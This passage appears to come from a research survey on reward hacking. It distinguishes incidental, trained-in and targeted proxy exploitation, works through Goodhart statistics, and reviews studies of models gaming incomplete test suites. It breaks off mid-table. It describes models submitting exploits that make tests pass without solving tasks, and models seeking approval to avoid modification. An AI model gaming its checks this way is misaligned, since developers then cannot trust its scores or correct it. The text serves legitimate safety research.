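# Experiments that distinguish incidental from targeted proxy exploitation in trained models

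## What makes proxy exploitation incidental or targeted

Proxy exploitation occurs when a machine-learning model gets a score that overstates how well it does its job. Developers can seldom directly measure what they want from a model, such as correct software or an honest summary, so they train it on a score they can compute, called a proxy. The proxy might be a rating from another model or the share of automated tests that a program passes. The true objective is what the developers hoped the proxy would measure. A high proxy score with a poor true result can have different causes. The procedure that picks the best-scoring outputs may have picked some that scored well by chance. Training may have reinforced a habit that exploits a flaw in the score. Or the model may internally represent whatever does the scoring and target the flaw. These causes call for different remedies, but they can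 produce the same output, so telling them apart takes experiments.

Most of the experiments involve reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model, seen as a rule for producing outputs, the policy. The evaluator can be a person, a reward model (a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer), a language model acting as judge, or a program such as a test suite. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these as lossy compressions of what developers want, because outputs of very different quality can get the same score.

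Coding is the clearest example. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build training tasks for coding models. They find a reported issue and its fix in a public code repository, reset the repository to an earlier state, and give the model the issue description. The model is rewarded for passing hidden tests, which is a proxy for fixing the issue correctly. These tests fail before the original fix and pass after it.

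Suppose developers ask a coding model for a program that sorts a long list of customer records within a time limit. The test suite checks that the program finishes in time and that the records come out in order, but not that every record is still there. A program that discards repeated records has less to sort, so it finishes in time and passes more often than a program of similar quality that keeps them. The share of tests passed is the proxy, and sorting the records without losing any is the true objective. Researchers would write a more complete test suite that also counts the records, and keep it out of training. Such a stand-in for the true objective is called a gold evaluator.

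Such gaps in test suites are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. Single-attempt attacks found hackable tasks in three current benchmarks: 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. These counts are best read as lower bounds, since a more persistent attacker might find more. Of the extra tests that language models wrote to close the gaps, 61.9% failed on the reference fix, so a gold evaluator built by adding tests can also be wrong unless someone runs it against a known good solution.

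### When an output counts as a hack

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy score while failing the true objective, whatever the cause. To count cases, researchers need cut-offs. Write P(x, a) for the proxy score of output a on task x, and G(x, a) for its gold score, both between 0 and 1. The output is a hack when

P(x, a) ≥ s and G(x, a) ≤ t

for a high threshold s and a low threshold t. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use this definition for coding models that they trained on an incomplete test suite. They set the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.1, with each score being the share of tests passed. The hack rate is the share of a model's outputs that meet both conditions.

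Beigi and colleagues label an output "narrow-honest" if it passes the proxy but has a gold score between the two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.8. The record-sorting program shows that this label can depend on the mix of gold tests. The program passes the gold tests whose lists contain no repeats and fails the rest. It scores 0.05 and counts as a hack if 95 of 100 gold tests contain repeats, but scores 0.60 and counts as narrow-honest if only 40 do. A hack rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the thresholds and roughly what the gold suite contains.

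The proxy–true gap, the proxy score minus the true score on a common scale, avoids the cut-offs. For a program with a perfect proxy score, the gap would be 0.95 in one case and 0.40 in the other. (Wang and colleagues subtract the proxy score from the true score, so their gap is negative when the proxy score is higher.) Neither measure indicates why the model produced its output.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

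Discussions of the causes usually start with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split the law into four mechanisms. In their setup, a regulator cannot observe the goal directly, so keeps only the states of the world where some metric is high.

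Regressional failure requires only noise in the metric. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, the highest-scoring option probably combines a high true value with a large positive error, so its true value will be predictably lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The players will be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* calls it seemingly the easiest kind of failure to beat, since a Bayesian can discount the score in advance. The two positions are compatible because one can anticipate the shortfall without being able to remove it.

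In extremal failure, selecting on a metric leads to cases where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can withstand, so a rule linking measured wind speed to damage fails for the strongest winds. The relation may always have been an approximation that was good enough within the observed range, or conditions may change past some boundary.

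Causal failure comes from intervening on the proxy. A teacher who alters grades raises the metric without changing what the pupils have learned, because the altered grades no longer reflect their learning.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras so they could kill them and collect the reward.

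The scheme has been influential in machine learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for instance, who measured how a gold score changes as one optimizes a proxy, used it to interpret their curves, and did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs. But it fits trained models awkwardly at one point. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the teacher who alters grades is a causal case only if the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is an agent whom somebody else is regulating, the same act belongs elsewhere. With a trained model, it is often unclear whether to treat the policy as part of the developers' own optimization or as a party with aims, and that is roughly what the experiments are trying to find out. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises a related objection: the adversarial category seems too broad to be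 of much use, and its definition refers to agents where regressional and extremal failure have statistical definitions. (The author was less sure of the second point and later largely made peace with it.)

### Why two categories are too few

A training algorithm can find a specific flaw in an evaluator and produce a model closely fitted to it, even when that model represents nothing about the evaluator. This is neither noise nor scheming by the model, so classifying all proxy exploitation as either accidental or deliberate leaves this case out.

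Evolutionary search produced examples well before language models did. GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and breeding from the variants that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers running it on a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, one variant deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the evaluation then gave full marks to it and all its peers. A program that returns an empty list is too simple to represent the tests, so its fit to their flaw came entirely from the search, which kept whatever scored well.

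A large gap also does not show that the search found any particular flaw. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) describes two evaluations of GenProg. One counted every patch that passed the tests and reported 55 of 105 bugs repaired. The other accepted only 2 of 105 as correct, though some of that difference may be due to subjective judgement about what a correct patch is. Some of the rejected patches may have been exploits like the empty list, and others just bad patches that the tests were too weak to catch, but the totals do not separate the two.

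Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model trained with reinforcement learning can reliably take actions that lead to high reward without representing the reward process. So a model that has learned an exploit may or may not be exploiting its evaluator on purpose. A third possibility is that the model has learned no exploit.

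### Three accounts of the same program

Incidental exploitation is a proxy–true gap that arises because selection favours outputs the proxy overrates. The model has learned no exploit and represents nothing about its evaluator. The clearest case is best-of-n sampling, drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, because the model itself never changes. If we draw 100 programs from a model with no training on the record-sorting tests, 95 might be too slow, 2 correct and fast, and 3 fast because an ordinary bug makes them drop repeated records. The five fast programs tie for the top score. Picking one of them at random yields a hack 60% of the time, up from 3% among the original programs, and a correct program 40% of the time, up from 2%. Selection has greatly improved true performance while also making the proxy much too optimistic.

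A trained-in exploit is a behaviour that training reinforced because it takes advantage of a specific flaw, and that the model repeats without representing the evaluator. Suppose developers apply reinforcement learning to the same model with the same tests. Each time a program that drops repeats earns a reward, the algorithm makes such programs slightly more likely. Eventually the model starts nearly every sorting program by dropping repeats, and it would keep doing so for a while even if the tests began to count records. The boundary with incidental exploitation is blurry, since even a single update that favours the bug is a small amount of learning. Researchers have to judge whether the gap comes from one repeated behaviour or from many unrelated errors.

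Exploitation is targeted if it depends causally on what the model represents about its evaluator. In this version the model drops the repeats because it represents the tests as checking order and speed but not the number of records. If it came to represent the tests as counting records, it would keep the repeats. The model doesn't have to verbalize this representation, be aware of it or intend any harm. A model that took the tests to be a full statement of what its user wanted, and wrote code to fit them, would qualify. Højmark and colleagues likewise leave motive out of their definition of reward-seeking, which is the degree to which behaviour depends causally on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that values approval for its own sake counts, and so does one that wants approval in order to avoid modification.

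All three routes can produce the same program, character for character. In each case, the program passes the incomplete test suite and fails the gold evaluator, which shows that it is a hack but not which route produced it. More data from the same fixed evaluator, or a more careful gold evaluator, will not identify the route.

In a single training run by Beigi and colleagues, the model's written reasoning about an exploit changed while the exploit stayed the same. At step 40, the model submits code that makes any comparison with the right answer succeed, and its reasoning treats this as a legitimate solution. At step 80, it submits the same exploit but expresses doubt. By step 140, it writes that the exploit does not solve the problem but that the tests will accept it. At all three points, the outputs pass the proxy and fail the gold suite. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives an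 output, so the sequence does not prove that a trained-in exploit became a targeted one, but it does show that the submitted code alone would reveal little about whether the exploit was targeted.

The difference affects what the model does later. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on how training selects among possible motivations, contrasts models that pursue reward, models that seek long-term power and play along in training, and "kludges" of narrower drives that happened to score well. All three would hack during training when they could. Outside training, a competent reward-seeker has reason to look for new routes to a high score, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue new strategies competently. A kludge is close to a bundle of trained-in exploits, while the other two would exploit their evaluators in a targeted way.

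### What each account predicts

Separating the accounts requires changing something in the experiment. The table lists six things an experimenter can change and what should follow from each definition. Cells marked "shared" hold a prediction that two accounts in that row have in common, so the result cannot distinguish between them. Optimization strength is how strongly the proxy has been optimized, measured by the number of samples compared, the number of training steps, or the KL divergence (how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point).

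| What the experimenter does | Incidental exploitation | Trained-in exploit | Targeted exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Raises optimization strength | Gap grows gradually, across many kinds of error | Gap can jump when the exploit takes hold (shared) | Gap can jump when the exploit takes hold (shared) |
| (b) Rescores the outputs with an evaluator that lacks the flaw | Modest losses on many outputs | Steep losses on outputs with the exploit (shared) | Steep losses on outputs with the exploit (shared) |
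| (c) Patches the evaluator and trains on | That error stops paying at the next selection; others remain | Exploit persists, then fades as it stops paying (shared) | The same if the model has no sign of the patch (shared); an immediate switch if it has |
| (d) Presents a new flaw | Hits it no more often than the starting model (shared) | The same, unless the old habit happens to hit it (shared) | Exploits it more often from the first encounter, if it can detect it |
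| (e) Changes what the model can see of its evaluator | No change (shared) | No change, unless the habit depends on a visible cue (shared) | Exploitation follows what the model can see |
| (f) Changes what the model believes about its evaluator | No change (shared) | No change (shared) | Behaviour follows the new belief, even a false one |

No row has three clearly different entries, so reaching a verdict on a model takes at least two kinds of experiment. The experiments in rows (a) and (b) mostly test whether the model has learned an exploit at all, and those in rows (d) to (f) mostly test whether the exploit is targeted.

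Several cells provide weaker evidence than they appear to. In row (a), error alone can make the true score fall, so a fall does not establish an exploit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, optimizing the proxy keeps raising the goal. They also construct a case in which the error is prone to extreme values and tends to be large where the goal is low, and optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

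The rescoring test in row (b) cannot distinguish a trained-in exploit from a targeted one, because the outputs it rescores are already fixed text. It can also give misleading results about incidental exploitation when the evaluator has one dominant flaw. In the best-of-100 draw above, three of the five top-scoring programs drop repeated records, and their scores would fall as much as those of a trained model's programs that do the same. Rescoring unselected outputs as well solves this problem, because only about 3% of the untrained model's programs drop repeated records, compared with nearly all of the trained model's.

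In row (c), a new exploit that follows a patch can be mistaken for a sign of intelligence. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to breed simulated creatures that jump. The experimenter first scored the height of the centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever body part had started lowest, and evolution produced a creature on a long pole that tipped over and swung its foot into the air. Evolution found this second flaw by blind search, without any representation of the scoring rule. A switch would count in favour of targeting if it happened so quickly that the new exploit had not yet earned any reward.

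Row (e) can mislead in a similar way. In another case from the same collection, Charles Ofria wanted to weed out mutations that made his digital organisms replicate faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the inputs characteristic of that environment. They seem to be playing dead to pass the test, and their behavior does depend on what they can detect of it, but it is a reflex that selection tied to a cue. A language model could acquire a similar reflex if some visible detail accompanied a flaw throughout training. Targeted exploitation can also be mistaken for incidental exploitation, because hiding the tests from a model that has already learned their weakness may not change its behavior.

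Row (f) comes closest to the definition of targeted exploitation, since it changes the model's representation of the evaluator and leaves the evaluator and the prompt alone. It is hard to do in practice because the experimenter has to change the model's belief about the evaluator without also changing its belief about what the user wants.

Different accounts can also fit the same model on different inputs. It might carry a reflex from one set of coding tasks, read the tests strategically in another, and show only ordinary selection error in conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, and a finding of targeted exploitation likewise holds only for the range specified.

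## What selection on error alone predicts as optimization increases

Researchers who suspect an exploit often start by plotting the true score against optimization strength. To interpret that curve, they need to know what it would look like if the model had learned no exploit. The simplest baseline treats each output's proxy score as its true score plus a random error, and assumes that optimization only selects the outputs with the highest proxy scores. As selection gets stronger, the average true score of the selected outputs can rise, level off or fall, depending on how often the error takes extreme values and whether it is related to the true score.

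### Independent, normal error

Write X for an output's true value, Z for the error and P = X + Z for the proxy score. If X and Z are independent and both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the average true value of outputs with score p is

E[X | P = p] = E[X] + (p − E[P]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

To derive this, call the fraction b and subtract bP from X. The covariance of X with P is Var(X), and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z), so the remainder X − bP is uncorrelated with P. Normal variables like these are independent when they are uncorrelated, so the remainder has the same average at every score. The expected true value therefore rises by b for each extra point of proxy score and, because b is positive, never falls. Gao and colleagues use this formula for regressional failure, and describe the optimization as divided between true value and noise in proportion to their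 variances.

Best-of-n sampling shows how large the effect is. The table gives the expected scores of the selected output when the true value has mean 0 and variance 1, first with an error variance of 1 and then with an error variance of 9.

| n | KL divergence | Proxy, error variance 1 | True value, error variance 1 | Proxy, error variance 9 | True value, error variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
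| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

For example, the best of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. With error variance 1, the proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, so its expected maximum is about 3.55, and half of that is true value. With error variance 9, a tenth of the proxy score is true value. At n = 10,000, the proxy score exceeds the true value by almost 11 points, but the selected output is still better than a typical one. A large and growing gap between proxy score and true value is therefore not evidence of an exploit.

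The KL column uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The derivation describes each output by its rank u, the share of the starting model's outputs that score lower. The highest-scoring of n draws has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the winning draw, and log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. If 5% of programs pass every test and the rest fail, best-of-n can at most pick a random passing program, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 20, or about 3.0.

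Even in this benign case, the proxy becomes less informative among the outputs it scores highest. When true value and error have equal variances, the correlation between proxy score and true value is 0.71 over all outputs but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation goes to zero, extremely slowly, as selection gets stricter. Plain noise would therefore produce a weak correlation among a model's top-scoring outputs.

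### Errors with heavier tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential. Suppose two outputs have true values 0 and 1. To score p, the better output needs an error of p − 1 and the worse one needs an error of p, so the score favours the better output to the extent that the smaller error is more likely. If the error is normal with variance 1, the smaller error is 12 times as likely at a score of 3, and over 13,000 times as likely at a score of 10. If the density of an error z instead falls off as a power law, in proportion to 1/z^3.5, the ratio is 4.1 at a score of 3, 1.4 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100. With this heavy-tailed error, a very high score is almost no evidence about the true value, because an extreme error could have produced it from nearly any output.

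El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through a case with this power law in which the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the true value's, so the proxy and the true value have a correlation of about 0.99999. The average true value rises from 0.5 without selection to about 0.999 when selection keeps roughly the top 0.1% of outputs. It then falls to about 0.93 for the top one in a million and 0.66 for the top one in 100 million, and in the limit it returns to 0.5. As a rough rule for such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 is unsafe for keeping less than the top 14%, which is about as selective as best-of-7. A correlation measured on ordinary outputs is little help in judging how far one can optimize a proxy unless one also knows the tails.

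*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value's, then as the score cutoff rises, the average true value of the outputs above it approaches the average before selection. If the error's tail is light enough, such as a normal error's, and the true value has no upper bound, that average grows without limit.

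Kwa and colleagues also show that heavy-tailed errors undermine KL divergence as a safeguard. Developers often penalize a policy for moving far from its starting point, in the hope that it will stay where the proxy is accurate. But suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. If a policy raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, its average proxy score rises by more than a point, while its true score hardly changes. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), whereas raising the average of a standard normal score by one point requires at least 0.5 nats. Training may not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues regard it as only one of many that score well.

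To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, using random strings and text from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have diverged from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings. Scores with a fixed maximum, such as the share of tests passed, cannot be heavy-tailed.

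### Why independent error cannot push the true value below its start

Heavy-tailed error can undo all the gains from selection, but if the error is independent of the true value, it cannot make the selected outputs worse on average than the unselected ones. Raising an output's true value while holding its error fixed raises its proxy score, so its chance of being the best of n cannot fall. Selection therefore never favours low true values over high ones. This argument needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. It also covers any method that reweights the starting model's outputs by an increasing function of the proxy score, including the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

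The guarantee is weaker for a plot that groups outputs by their exact proxy score. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is either 0 or 0.9. A score of 1.1 can come only from a true value of 0.2, which is below the average of 0.5, although outputs that score at least 1.1 have an average true value of 0.6. This dip cannot happen if both distributions are symmetric with a single peak. Of two true values equally far above and below the mean, the higher one needs a smaller error to reach a given above-average score, and smaller errors are at least as common.

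### When the error depends on the true value

The independence assumption cannot hold for many proxies. If the proxy score and the true value both run from 0 to 1, the error cannot be positive when the true value is 1 or negative when it is 0. Learned reward models can also break independence. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better. The model learns to reward length in every case, so past some point extra words make an answer worse but raise its score. They attribute the falls in their gold scores mainly to this kind of extremal failure, and Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependence between error and true value explains those falls.

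Dependence alone does not have to do any harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi keep the normal distributions but let the error and true value have a covariance c. The slope of the expected true value at high scores then becomes

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

Under their condition that the true value varies more than the error, the slope is always positive. Otherwise it can be negative. For instance, it is −0.25 when Var(X) = 1, Var(Z) = 4 and c = −1.5. The proxy and the true value are then negatively correlated, so optimization lowers the expected true value from the first step. Under joint normality, the expected true value is a linear function of the proxy score, so no choice of c can make it rise and then fall. That pattern requires the relation between error and true value to change as scores increase.

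A proxy can be right on average at every level of quality and still mislead. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for outputs whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. At very high scores, a mediocre output with a lucky error is far more common than an excellent output, so the average true value stops growing. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but high scores still favour the better outputs within the mediocre range, so the limit should be 1.)

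El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which true values run from zero down to minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but worse outputs have heavier-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected outputs goes to minus infinity. Checking only the error's average and variance at each true value would not reveal this problem.

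When the error and the true value are dependent, a heavier tail can do less harm than a lighter one. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a goal that optimization drives to its minimum, the average true value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail, so the goal collapses faster when the tail is lighter. The two papers also define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law strong when the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call it strong only when the goal goes to its minimum, so they classify a case where the goal rises and then returns to its starting level as weak, while the 2024 definition makes it strong.

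Selection without learning can cause a severe failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users' preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen, and scored it with a proxy that underestimated this drift. They drew 100,000 settings of the algorithm at random instead of training it on the proxy, so it had no opportunity to learn an exploit. Proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8 across these settings. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best available setting had a true score of 56,539.

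### How reinforcement learning can turn against its goal

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and the policy's true score can fall even if the proxy has no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically for small environments with finitely many states and actions. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Both the proxy and the true objective are linear on this solid, so each has a fixed direction of steepest increase.

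Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true score's direction, the true score rises too. Then the policy hits a face, where it cannot do more of one thing without doing less of another. From there it can only slide along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true score.

Suppose the true objective is x, the proxy is x + y, and no policy can have 2x + y above 3 or y above 5. Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0 and raises both together until each equals 1. After that, raising the proxy requires giving up one unit of x for every two units of y gained. Training ends at x = −1 and y = 5. In this second phase, the proxy rises from 2 to 4 while the true score falls from 1 to −1, below its starting point of 0.

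Karwowski and colleagues optimized proxies at various distances from the true reward in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. In 19.3% of cases, the true score ended below its peak. That share depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models. The experiment does show that the true score can fall even when the learner is unsophisticated. Their algorithm computed each policy from a table of rewards, and such a policy could not represent an evaluator.

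In this account, the proxy reward rises more slowly per unit of movement each time the policy hits a new face of the feasible region, so a slowdown can warn that the true reward may fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that stops training when this rate drops below a threshold, which depends on how far apart the directions of the proxy and true rewards might be. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

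### What the shape of the curve can decide

If best-of-n sampling from a fixed model lowers the average true value below its starting level, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, then the error cannot be independent of the true value. The drop does not show that the model has learned an exploit, because extremal failure under selection alone can also cause it.

Under the rank formula, the expected true value for best-of-n is the average true value at each proxy rank, weighted by n·u^(n−1). Two models with the same average at every rank therefore have identical curves, even if those averages arise for different reasons. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the true score, except among the highest-scoring few per cent, where they made the true score decline as the proxy rose. The expected true score under best-of-n first rose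 and then fell as n increased, although they had trained no policy against the proxy.

A best-of-n curve can also recover after a fall. Khalaf and colleagues argue that such a curve changes direction at most once, but it can do so more often. Suppose outputs are good only if their proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99. The chance of a good output is 41% for a single draw, rises to 63% at n = 3, falls to 29% at n = 25, and then climbs towards 100%. An experimenter who stopped at n = 25 would conclude that optimizing this proxy was harmful.

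Training can make true performance fall below its starting level for additional reasons. The cause could be a trained-in exploit or targeted exploitation, or training might weaken a skill that the proxy does not measure, without any exploit.

A model's average true score can rise even as the model learns an exploit. Suppose its true score starts at 0.50 on each of 1,000 tasks. Training teaches it to hack 100 of them, where its true score drops to zero, and raises its true score on the other 900 to 0.70. Its average rises to 0.63. Sudden jumps in the true-score curve are also hard to interpret, because their sharpness depends on the horizontal axis. If the policy moved quickly during a few training steps, the same change can look abrupt when plotted against steps and gradual when plotted against KL divergence.

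Best-of-n sampling from the starting model is a useful baseline for a trained model, because the starting model has not been trained on the proxy. If the trained model has a much lower true score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, selection among the starting model's ordinary outputs does not explain the difference. Training may have reinforced a particular exploit, or it may have shifted the model toward outputs that the starting model almost never produces and that the proxy overrates for many unrelated reasons. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to check which outputs lose their high scores when the evaluator changes.

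## Measured gaps between proxy and true score

Plotting a true score against optimization strength takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters, and later studies have also used automatic evaluators to provide the true score.

### A reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions, as their gold evaluator and defined its score as the true objective. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They used 100,000 of these comparisons, with a tenth set aside for validation, to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each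 proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded the gold score during optimization.

Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score. The fitted laws are

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

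The constants α and β differ between methods and can vary with the proxy. Roughly, α sets the early gains and β sets how fast they erode.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero at e times that distance. Since KL divergence is d², best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the peak's KL divergence, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gains at most 1.25, at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples.

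Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on up to 60,000. This was a true advance prediction, but a smaller extrapolation than the sample counts suggest. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises the KL divergence from about 6 to 10 nats, so d, its square root, grows by only 30%.

Larger proxy reward models helped predictably. For best-of-n, α and β both changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

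The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers (gold score 0.48), a description of a tornado highest among 100 (−0.34), and a description of a pothole highest among 30,000 (0.55). The tornado and pothole answers share no obvious trick, as one would expect if the exploitation were incidental. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

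### Why the gold score fell

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the expected gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that either the noise has some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart failure, probably extremal, is involved.

They also suggest a way to estimate the two kinds of failure from the fitted constants. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so the amount by which its slope exceeds α would measure regressional failure, and β would mostly measure extremal failure. This interpretation is loose because they expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in these curves, and a straight line fit the best-of-n proxy scores poorly.

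The reading leads to a prediction about retraining. Suppose developers train k reward models in succession and use each one for an equal share of the total distance d. If every stage follows the same law, the total gain is k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which is βd log k more than with a single reward model. New reward models would reduce the losses in the β term but not the regressional shortfall. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it, and they noted that it must fail when the stages become very short.

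The policy never changed in the best-of-n runs, so selection alone must explain the fall in the true score. Khalaf and colleagues call this inference-time reward hacking. Their abstract describes the rise and fall as inevitable, but their theorem also allows the true score to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson sampling, which could serve as a selection-only baseline for reinforcement learning. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. When proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average proxy score. An experimenter could use it to estimate the true score that an ideal KL-penalized policy would reach by reweighting the starting model's outputs.

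Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. They looked more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and true score at first, but its true score later reached a higher peak. If training had reinforced a damaging exploit early on, that peak would probably have been lower than the one for best-of-n.

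For a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably changing the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold score was therefore similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Random and systematic error under an exact evaluator

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which experimenters can set the proportions of different kinds of reward error, which they can't do with a learned reward model. A set of rules determines whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the user's role and whether the data includes credentials. The model receives the rules, the case and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

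There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can determine exactly which features mattered. It finds every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Its recall is the largest share of any single reason that it cites. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

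Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against degraded evaluators, while the exact program scored every output. Two of the evaluators had systematic flaws. The sufficiency evaluator checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the recall-only evaluator ignored precision, so neither penalized citing irrelevant features. To simulate random error, they flipped each feature between cited and not cited with a fixed probability before scoring. An outcome-only evaluator checked only the word "allowed" or "blocked".

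The table shows the results, with two values for experiments run with two random seeds. The starting model's true score was 0.731. Final true scores come from 96 held-out cases, while the gaps and citation counts are rougher measurements made during training.

| Evaluator used in training | Final true score | Proxy–true gap | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
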